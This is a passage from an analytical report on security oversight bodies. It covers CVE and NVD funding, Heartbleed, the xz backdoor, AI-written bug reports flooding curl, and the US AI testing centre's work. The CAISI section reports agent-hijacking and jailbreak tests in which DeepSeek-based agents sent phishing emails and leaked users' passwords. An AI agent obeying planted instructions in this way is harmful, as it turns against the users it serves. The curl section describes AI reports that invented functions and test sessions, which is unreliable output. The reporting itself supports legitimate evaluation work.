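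MITRE, a non-profit, runs the CVE list under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US government body. The US government has always been the programme's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. NIST runs a second service, the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to each entry, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Security teams use these details to decide what to fix first.

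On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its contract would expire the next day. A board member recalled in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025) that the letter leaked almost immediately. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), MITRE said the website would stay up but no new flaws would be added after 16 April. CISA was facing deep cuts to its budget and staff at the time.

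The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that the $57.8 million contract already gave CISA an option to continue until March 2026. CISA said it used the option on 15 April, so the list never stopped. But the list could have stopped growing because an agency let a contract expire, without the kind of debate and vote that Congress held on closing the Office of Technology Assessment.

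The scare led others to prepare for a repeat. Some board members set up a CVE Foundation to look for ways to run the list without depending on one government, and a private firm reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply ran out. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was also developing its own system, but its database uses CVE numbers, so it is less of a backup than it appears.

CISA argued that it should stay in charge, warning in a September 2025 statement that private bodies have conflicts of interest and may put "shareholder value over national security". This is a reasonable objection to handing the list to a security company, which could favour its own customers, but a weaker one to a non-profit foundation or to the Institute for Security and Technology's proposal that several governments share the cost. CISA also said that month that it was considering more varied sources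 of funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*.

### The database that fell behind

In early 2024 NIST began to fall behind in adding details to new entries in the National Vulnerability Database, and it never caught up. Submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Its analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but the backlog still grew. The NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference in April 2026, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

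That month NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw it lists. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be using and to flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses. It still lists the others but sets no date for analysing them, and it moved the backlog from before March 2026 into the same category. NIST acknowledges that the new rules may miss some serious flaws, and users can email it to request an analysis.

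These priorities are sensible for a US agency with too few analysts. But a flaw in software that no federal agency uses can now wait indefinitely for analysis unless attackers exploit it or somebody asks, even if the software is common in foreign hospitals or small businesses. NIST has also stopped routinely scoring a flaw's severity when the organisation that submitted the flaw has already done so. That organisation is often the software's maker, which has a reason to play the flaw down.

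### Where both services stood in late 2026

By early 2026 the CVE list's funding looked much safer. The CVE Board (2026) heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA had renegotiated the contract and apparently given the programme a protected place in its budget. The board member Pete Allor said the programme had previously competed with other projects for leftover money. But MITRE refused to show the contract even to a board member who repeatedly asked to see it, so outsiders cannot judge how long the money will last or what would end it.

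In June, some members of Congress were planning to put the CVE programme on a firmer basis by writing CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that overly rigid rules could keep the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). In September, CISA published a plan to make entries more accurate. Experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to tell whether entries were improving (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

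Meanwhile, AI tools were finding flaws much faster. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September and forecasts 96,000 for the year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. If both counts use the same definition, the rate rose from about 8,000 new entries a month to about 16,000. At its record 2025 pace, NIST could analyse fewer than half of the year's flaws.

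In August, NIST asked the public how it should rebuild the database, including how AI could help, and took comments until 13 October. In one reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes to the whole system. For now, the database still lists every vulnerability, but its analysis of them is incomplete.

### A conflicting mission and a single payer

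Dual EC and the CVE scare both happened because people relied on the US government for security work, but they need different remedies. In the Dual EC case, more funding would have let NIST hire an expert on elliptic curves. That might not have been enough, because NIST already knew about the possible trapdoor and still gave way to the NSA, which had a reason to want one. NIST needed the independence to refuse, and a rule against constants of unexplained origin would have made refusing easier.

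Independence from NSA would not help the CVE list. CISA let the list's contract come within a day of expiring even though it wanted the list to continue. Having several funders would make a sudden stop less likely, but they could disagree about who should pay. They also would not by themselves solve the backlog, which comes from the large number of new flaws. A law would help less than it might seem, since the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment did not keep that office funded.

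## OpenSSL and xz: security code checked by volunteers

Outside researchers could spot the possible trapdoor in Dual EC because NIST had published the algorithm. Open-source projects publish the entire program, and anyone may read, change and reuse it. Much of the code that protects the internet is open-source, and its maintainers, who decide which changes go in, are often a handful of volunteers. No regulator approves their releases, so oversight comes almost entirely from outside programmers, academics and companies that use the code.

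People who are free to read open source code don't necessarily have a reason to do so. Supporters of open source have long argued that code everyone can read will have many checkers, or as the programmer Eric Raymond put it in the 1990s, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Yet Heartbleed, a mistake in OpenSSL discovered in 2014, had exposed a large share of the world's secure websites for two years. In 2024 somebody exploited a volunteer's trust to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers, in a program called xz.

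### A missing length check

OpenSSL is a library of code that many web servers use to encrypt their connections with visitors. In 2012 it gained a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and a number giving its length, and the second sends the same message back.

OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was true. If an attacker sent 5 bytes and claimed to have sent 60,000, the server would return the 5 bytes, followed by the next 59,995 bytes in its memory. Those might include passwords, or the secret key that proves a website is genuine. The core of the repair is a single check that discards the message if the claimed length plus the lengths of the message's other parts exceeds the number of bytes received.

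The programmer who wrote the feature had also helped write its specification, and one of OpenSSL's core developers reviewed the code, but both missed the mistake. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) dates the faulty code to 31 December 2011 and its release to 14 March 2012. When OpenSSL announced the flaw on 7 April 2014, anyone had been able to read the released code for almost 25 months.

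The same researchers estimated that 24 to 55 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. Nobody could count them directly, because many sites installed the repair within hours. The upper figure is based on two findings: 60 percent of secure sites still had the heartbeat feature two days later, and 91 percent of those ran server software known to be affected. The lower figure includes only sites that ran affected software and also supported two other features introduced in the same version of OpenSSL. Netcraft, an internet survey company, put the share at 17.5 percent, or about half a million website certificates, perhaps because it also surveyed less popular sites.

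Neel Mehta, a security employee at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently on 2 April. According to *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, Mehta's team was reviewing the source code, while Codenomicon was using a tool that sends a program malformed messages to see how it reacts. Codenomicon's method, unlike source code review, does not depend on open code.

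Google repaired its own servers on the day of the discovery but told OpenSSL's developers only on 1 April, a day after the internet company CloudFlare had learned of the flaw. Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, found out when the public did. No one had the authority to decide who should hear first, so it depended on personal contacts.

All but five of the 100 most popular sites had fixed the flaw within a day, but 3 percent of secure sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. Durumeric and colleagues wrote to the operators of vulnerable machines in two waves, using the second group as a comparison for the first. Operators who got a message were 47 percent more likely to install the repair. Outsiders could therefore increase repairs by contacting operators, but they could not make anyone comply.

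The researchers found no sign in traffic records from four sites that anyone had used the flaw before it was announced. Attempts began less than a day later. Their scanner had a bug that made it record a site as safe when a test timed out, and they estimated that it missed between 6.5 and 10.5 percent of vulnerable sites.

### Four programmers and $2,000 in donations

OpenSSL had four programmers at the time, and only one worked on it full-time, according to Techdirt's *The World's Email Encryption Software Relies On One Guy*. An article in ACM Queue cited a figure of about $2,000 a year in donations, enough to pay a good programmer for roughly 20 hours, while the project had more than half a million lines of code to maintain. The article also called the project's bug tracker "write-only", meaning that people filed reports and nobody dealt with them.

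OpenSSL had more money than the donations figure suggests, because its foundation also earned income from support contracts and consulting, though never as much as $1 million in a year. But customers paid for features they wanted, and very few paid for a review of old code. US defence agencies had supported the project for a decade, mostly to get versions certified under a federal standard. The foundation was also short of people. When Heartbleed became public, it had about $100,000 of signed contracts that it could not start, because the few people who knew the code well enough were busy.

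Banks, governments and large technology companies all relied on OpenSSL, and any of them could have paid for a review. Presumably each assumed that somebody else had done it. Linux Pro Magazine's *Who pays free crypto developers?* concluded that the flaw survived because hardly anyone was looking.

### Money after the disaster

Heartbleed embarrassed technology companies into contributing money. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and others agreed to give $300,000 each over three years, according to a post on the Linux news site LXer. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that technology companies support, collected industry money in a new Core Infrastructure Initiative. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers for three years and a security audit, according to OpenSSL's (2023) account of its finances.

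The project knew that this money would run out and tried several ways to replace it. Selling support worked. By August 2023 it had just over 70 support contracts, which paid for eight full-time staff, up from one. But this makes the project's income depend on what customers will buy, which is mainly help with old versions and with certification.

In 2022, Germany began paying for open-source maintenance through a public fund that later became the Sovereign Tech Agency. Such a fund can support code that no customer would pay for, but it depends on a government's budget, as the Office of Technology Assessment did.

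OpenSSL could attract money because it had become famous. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, has said he is jealous of projects that once shipped a terrible bug, since some of them could then hire engineers. Code that has never caused a disaster gets much less attention. In June 2022 the maintainer of xz still described it as "an unpaid hobby project".

### How an attacker became a maintainer of xz

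The xz program compresses files, and most people who depend on it have never heard of it. Lasse Collin, with some help, designed its file format between 2005 and 2008 and continued to maintain the software. On some versions of Linux, the program that lets people log in from another computer also loads part of xz, so control of xz could give an attacker control of those machines.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code records. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four contributions. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether one version of xz still had a maintainer.

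Collin apologised and said Jia Tan might take a bigger role. The complaints got harsher, and Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens replied with sympathy and suggested he hand over part of the project. At the end of June, Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

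The complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, so the complainers were probably invented to wear Collin down. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release of xz for the first time and, two days later, arranged for Google's automated testing service to send its bug reports to Jia Tan. The attacker would then be among the first to learn of any problem the service found.

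Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, about 28 months after that first harmless improvement. Reading the public code would probably not have revealed it. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explained that the repository looked normal because the attacker had disguised most of the malicious code as test files. Another part was only in the packaged version that Linux distributors download. Jia Tan then pressed the distributors to adopt the new release, and more unknown accounts supported the request.

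Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor in xz by chance rather than through an audit. Over several weeks, he had noticed that remote logins were slow and used too much processing power on computers running a development version of Debian, one of the main versions of Linux. A tool that checks how programs use memory was also reporting errors. He at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz. On 28 March he privately warned Debian and other distributors, and the next day he published the evidence in an email titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Debian had already gone back to an older version of xz.

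The backdoor had been out for nearly five weeks by then. It had reached development versions of Debian and the test release of Fedora 40, another version of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run. People testing Red Hat's versions of Linux had seen a symptom before Freund did, when they ran into memory errors in xz early in March. The person responsible for investigating those errors was Jia Tan, the attacker, who responded as a conscientious maintainer would, with a plausible explanation and a new release that made the errors go away.

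### Did openness work?

Defenders of open source reply, with good reason, that openness allowed people to find and fix both problems. Mehta's team read the source of a program that Google did not own. Freund could trace a slow login to somebody else's code and publish proof that others could check within hours. A customer who noticed the same slowness in a closed product could have done little but complain to the seller, who might have kept quiet.

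However, openness helped much more with fixing the flaws than with finding them. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Codenomicon's method would have worked on a closed product too, and Freund started from a symptom that a more careful attacker might have avoided. Both cases are known only because somebody found the flaw. Nobody knows how many similar flaws remain, so two successes are weak evidence that the system catches most of them.

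The OpenSSL and xz cases show that volunteers tend not to check dull code, such as code for heartbeat messages or a compression format. They choose their own work and get little credit for confirming that old code is fine. Dull code gets even less attention as software ages, because people stop thinking about parts that appear to work.

Slow attacks on trust exploit reviewers' habit of judging changes one at a time. Jia Tan's early changes were harmless. The French drug committees made a similar mistake when they considered each report about Mediator separately, although no one was arranging the reports to mislead them. Paying a second maintainer would have taken much of the pressure off Collin, but a patient attacker could have applied for that job too.

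### AI reports and the curl bug bounty

AI systems can review code that volunteers find dull, and by 2026 they had greatly changed who looks for flaws. The change is clearest at curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations. The project used to pay a bug bounty to anyone who reported a real security flaw.

In 2025 people began to flood curl with nonsensical AI-written reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that described a function that did not exist, a crash that did not happen and a made-up test session. According to LWN, a Linux news site, curl added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four admitted it, people stopped doing so. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account. Each report took the sender almost no effort and might earn a reward, but a maintainer had to spend time dismissing it.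 Curl shut down its bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

The false alarms then subsided, but reports kept coming. The project had also left HackerOne, the website through which it received them, but returned in March. Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes submissions that were both more numerous and better. By autumn, almost none were invented. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all were written with AI, and most described something real.

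Ending the bounty may have driven off people who only wanted money, but better AI models are probably the larger reason, since good reports kept increasing without a reward. Curl may not be typical. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reported a Linux Foundation survey in which junk was still worst for large projects, whose maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

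Some of the new findings are serious. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl, found with the company's scanning service for open-source code, that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high severity, the first to get that rating since 2023. They released a fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less severe flaws.

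Other reports matter very little. In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last report warned of a weakness that its own suggested fix would have created.

### More flaws found than repaired

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its whole search of open-source software. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

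| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check. Only about 12 percent of the reported flaws had a known repair, though the number of repairs will rise because they take time. Anthropic also had many confirmed findings that it did not yet have the capacity to report.

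The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they checked, while curl's maintainers accepted only 11 percent of their 45. The figures differ mainly because the firms count a bug as valid even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, while curl's maintainers count only bugs that could realistically hurt a user. By the firms' standard, 41 of the 45 curl findings, or 91 percent, were real problems. The AI models were therefore mostly right that a problem existed, but poor at judging whether it was important.

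That judgement takes up the maintainers' time. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. Several people often run the same tools and report the same flaw, which adds to the number of reports the team has to assess.

AI therefore eases the shortage of people willing to search old and tedious code, which explains Heartbleed, but it worsens the shortage of people who know a program well enough to decide what a finding means and change the code safely. The second shortage could also make attacks like the one on xz easier, because many more maintainers are now exhausted. Jia Tan succeeded because Collin was exhausted and grateful for help.

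One remedy is for the people who run the AI models to sort the findings before reporting them. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. This is more work for the companies, but they are the ones who chose to look for bugs.

### Repairs that nobody has to make

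Open-source projects generally give their software away without any guarantee, so the law does not require them to fix a flaw, even after a perfect report. Stenberg explains on his blog that curl's developers fix flaws because they are proud of the project's record and because some of them sell support for it.

In July 2026 curl's maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for the month. Curl assigns CVE numbers to its own flaws, and the rules for bodies that do this required a response to some critical reports within 72 hours. Stenberg told the people in charge that curl would ignore this requirement, and it faced no consequences. The maintainers were enormously relieved by the break. They kept serving paying customers, so a worried company could have bought a support contract, but none did. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users were not worried. Each may also have been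 content to wait for the free repair, as OpenSSL's users had been before 2014.

On 26 October the project went further and began handling all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Attackers can read the same discussions before a fix is released. Stenberg accepted that this puts users at slightly greater risk, but saw no other way for the team to cope.

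More funding came during the year, much of it from companies that make the AI models. Six firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, pledged $12.5 million in March to help maintainers deal with AI-written reports, according to The Daily Perspective's *Big Tech funds rescue for overwhelmed open source maintainers* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million for open-source security in August, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. The $35 million is in credits for Anthropic's models. The credits can help a project write and test repairs, but they don't give maintainers an income.

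Companies have also begun to contribute staff. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a shared team, staffed and funded by its member companies, that will repair and disclose flaws in critical open-source software. If an important program has no active maintainer, Akrites will take on that role. This would help with abandoned code, but it would not have covered xz, which seemed to have a very active maintainer, Jia Tan, in early 2024.

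## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The US government's centre for testing AI models is part of the state, but it can't make AI developers fix the flaws it finds, just as researchers can't make anyone repair flaws in open-source software. It tests the models that companies agree to share, and no law requires the companies or other government departments to act on the results. Outside evaluators also test American models, so the United States does not have state-only oversight of frontier AI. But the centre lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish during 2026, which shows how quickly a government can weaken its own evaluator.

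### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in October 2023 as part of an executive order on AI. It placed the institute in NIST, the agency that had published the Dual EC standard. According to the EA Crux Project, a wiki, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to their models. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and in June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

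The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. It tests for "demonstrable risks", such as AI models helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and checks foreign models for hidden backdoors. It is also supposed to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help the United States dominate international standards. The centre therefore has to both examine American developers and promote them. The US government wrote this closeness to industry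 into the centre's duties, whereas the French drug agency drifted into working jointly with industry.

### Access by agreement

In May 2026 the centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that such agreements let the centre test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals may make it hard to measure what a model is able to do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

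This is far more access than an ordinary customer gets. The centre's staff are also some of the best technical people in Washington, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

However, the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include other frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The results for an American model could therefore already be kept private long before anyone ordered a halt to publication. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, removed a description of the newer agreements from its website later in May without explanation.

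The centre is also short of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. By the higher estimates that Stein and colleagues collected, thorough testing of a single model could occupy all 40 for a month.

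### What it found about DeepSeek

The centre's evaluations of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, show what it could do when it published its findings. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the American models' lead was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more.

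The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The centre gave malicious instructions to AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, to try to divert them from their tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey than those built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, some sent phishing emails or handed over their users' passwords. The centre also tried jailbreaking, or phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards. With one common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

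Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests did not measure anything so broad. Their results also suited a government competing with China, which is a reason to examine the methods carefully.

The second evaluation gives some reason to trust those methods. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, the centre used nine benchmarks from a suite it had committed to in advance, so it could not pick the tests that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

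To combine the results, the centre borrowed a method from the design of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models solved which tasks. The centre reports ability on a scale where every 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by more than ten. If DeepSeek V4 solves a certain task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten.

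DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own report, based on tests that the company had selected, put it level with models only two months old. Some of the scores suggest why the two reports differed:

| Benchmark | Questions kept private? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | no | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | no | 100% | 97% |
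| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | no | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | mostly | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | yes | 78% | 44% |

A model can do well on public questions because they, or close copies, were in its training data, which shouldn't be the case for private ones. That is probably only part of the explanation. DeepSeek V4 also scored poorly, at 32 percent against 71, on a cyber benchmark built from a university's hacking challenges, although the centre had to estimate the DeepSeek score from part of the test. The model may be weaker at the kinds of task that DeepSeek left out of its report.

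In 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. But in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which did not fit Lutnick's message.

### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns started as the centre's director. The reason is not well documented. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the government had declared it a supply chain risk.

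Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation, and a department official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the post was still vacant.

### Executive Order 14409

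On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how capable AI models are in cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are above the threshold for a "covered frontier model". NIST is among the agencies that advise on the process, but the order does not mention the testing centre.

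Under the order, developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for the review. The government helps choose the partners. The order rules out using this provision to create a compulsory licence for new models.

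There are good reasons to involve NSA. It knows more about breaking into computers than NIST does, and some of that knowledge is secret. Classified test questions are unlikely to end up in a model's training data. The Congressional Research Service thought early access might help agencies find weaknesses and likely abuses sooner.

It also listed several ways the scheme could fail. Developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. The order relies on existing budgets, and a government store of sensitive details about many companies' models would be an attractive target for spies.

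A more basic problem is that NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside NSA can catch a mistake, and proposes having government-funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, check the work. The Dual EC case supports the objection, since outsiders could examine that algorithm because it was published, but they cannot examine a classified benchmark. NSA may also have its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers, which would give it a reason to keep the details secret.

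Another gap in the order is that only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. The order would not cover a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking. The testing centre's duties still include biological and chemical weapons, so that work depends on the centre keeping its staff and access.

The administration finished the voluntary review framework by its deadline of 1 August. When it was about to brief companies, it would not comment on whether it would ever make the document public, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. If the framework stayed unpublished, companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without being able to read it.

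### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was to continue testing models for the government's own use. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

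The executive order did not itself require silence. It lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The halt was also only partial, at least at first. On 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable downloadable model at the time of its release. Six days later the centre and Britain published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The wording of the instruction is not public. It may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions.

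In December 2025 the centre was still publishing scores for how closely models followed Chinese Communist Party talking points (NIST, 2025). Its later summary of the GLM-5.2 findings covers capabilities, safeguards and security but includes no such score.

In late 2026 the centre was apparently still publishing advice on how to test models, but no longer the results of its own tests. By November, ABC News was reporting that it had stopped publishing its research, which was not quite right. In early December NIST listed two new documents from the centre among its AI news. One was guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. The other was a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its users, and was open for comment until 22 February 2027. The list showed no more recent model evaluation than that of Kimi K3 in July.

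The security argument for withholding results is reasonable in some cases. Attackers could learn from a report that describes how a model broke into a network, and rivals could learn what is coming from a report on an unreleased model. The argument is much weaker for overall scores, since the centre published the PortBench results while keeping the questions secret. It is weaker still for the censorship tests, because an attacker probably could not use the knowledge that a chatbot repeats propaganda.

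Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that other researchers build on the centre's findings and that American businesses had learned from those findings about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

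Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the centre had lost its directors, taken down documents about its agreements and stopped publishing assessments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. In his AI Action Plan of 2025, Trump had told the centre to research this and publish the results "as appropriate". Citing press reports, Khanna treated Fall's departure as another dismissal by the White House, which conflicts with the Commerce Department's account.

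### Closer to the White House

In October the White House was reportedly taking more direct control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from the news site The Information, citing an unnamed White House official. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre, so they may have had a say in running it since about April.

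The Associated Press story in November relied on two former officials, also unnamed, who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are consistent, but neither has a named source, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

The White House official gave practical reasons for the change, telling The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. Events in June support this account. The government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, as Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported. So the US government could restrict a model even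 without a licensing law, but the centre had little to do with it. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and Fall was briefed on its capabilities, but the decision came out of a struggle between the president's advisers.

Even good tests are of little use if decision-makers ignore them. Moving the centre's leaders closer to the president could solve that problem, and supporters hope it would also bring the centre more money.

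Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration was too open to outside interests for people to trust its oversight of AI. Nobody has produced an example of the White House changing a finding, but outsiders could not detect such a change because the testing centre does not publish its results.

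### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no direct regulatory powers either, so it cannot force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. It is much larger than the American centre. The Associated Press puts the US budget at one-eighth of AISI's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's, or a little under $90 million, and its staff at more than three times the centre's. The funding ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts the loan.

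Developers give AISI access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that the American centre had found. The public can therefore judge AISI's work much better than the American centre's, though the American centre may have reported findings privately.

UK AISI has also kept publishing results. It says it uses narrow tasks to test single cyber skills, and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. The range it used in the joint assessment with CAISI has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average.

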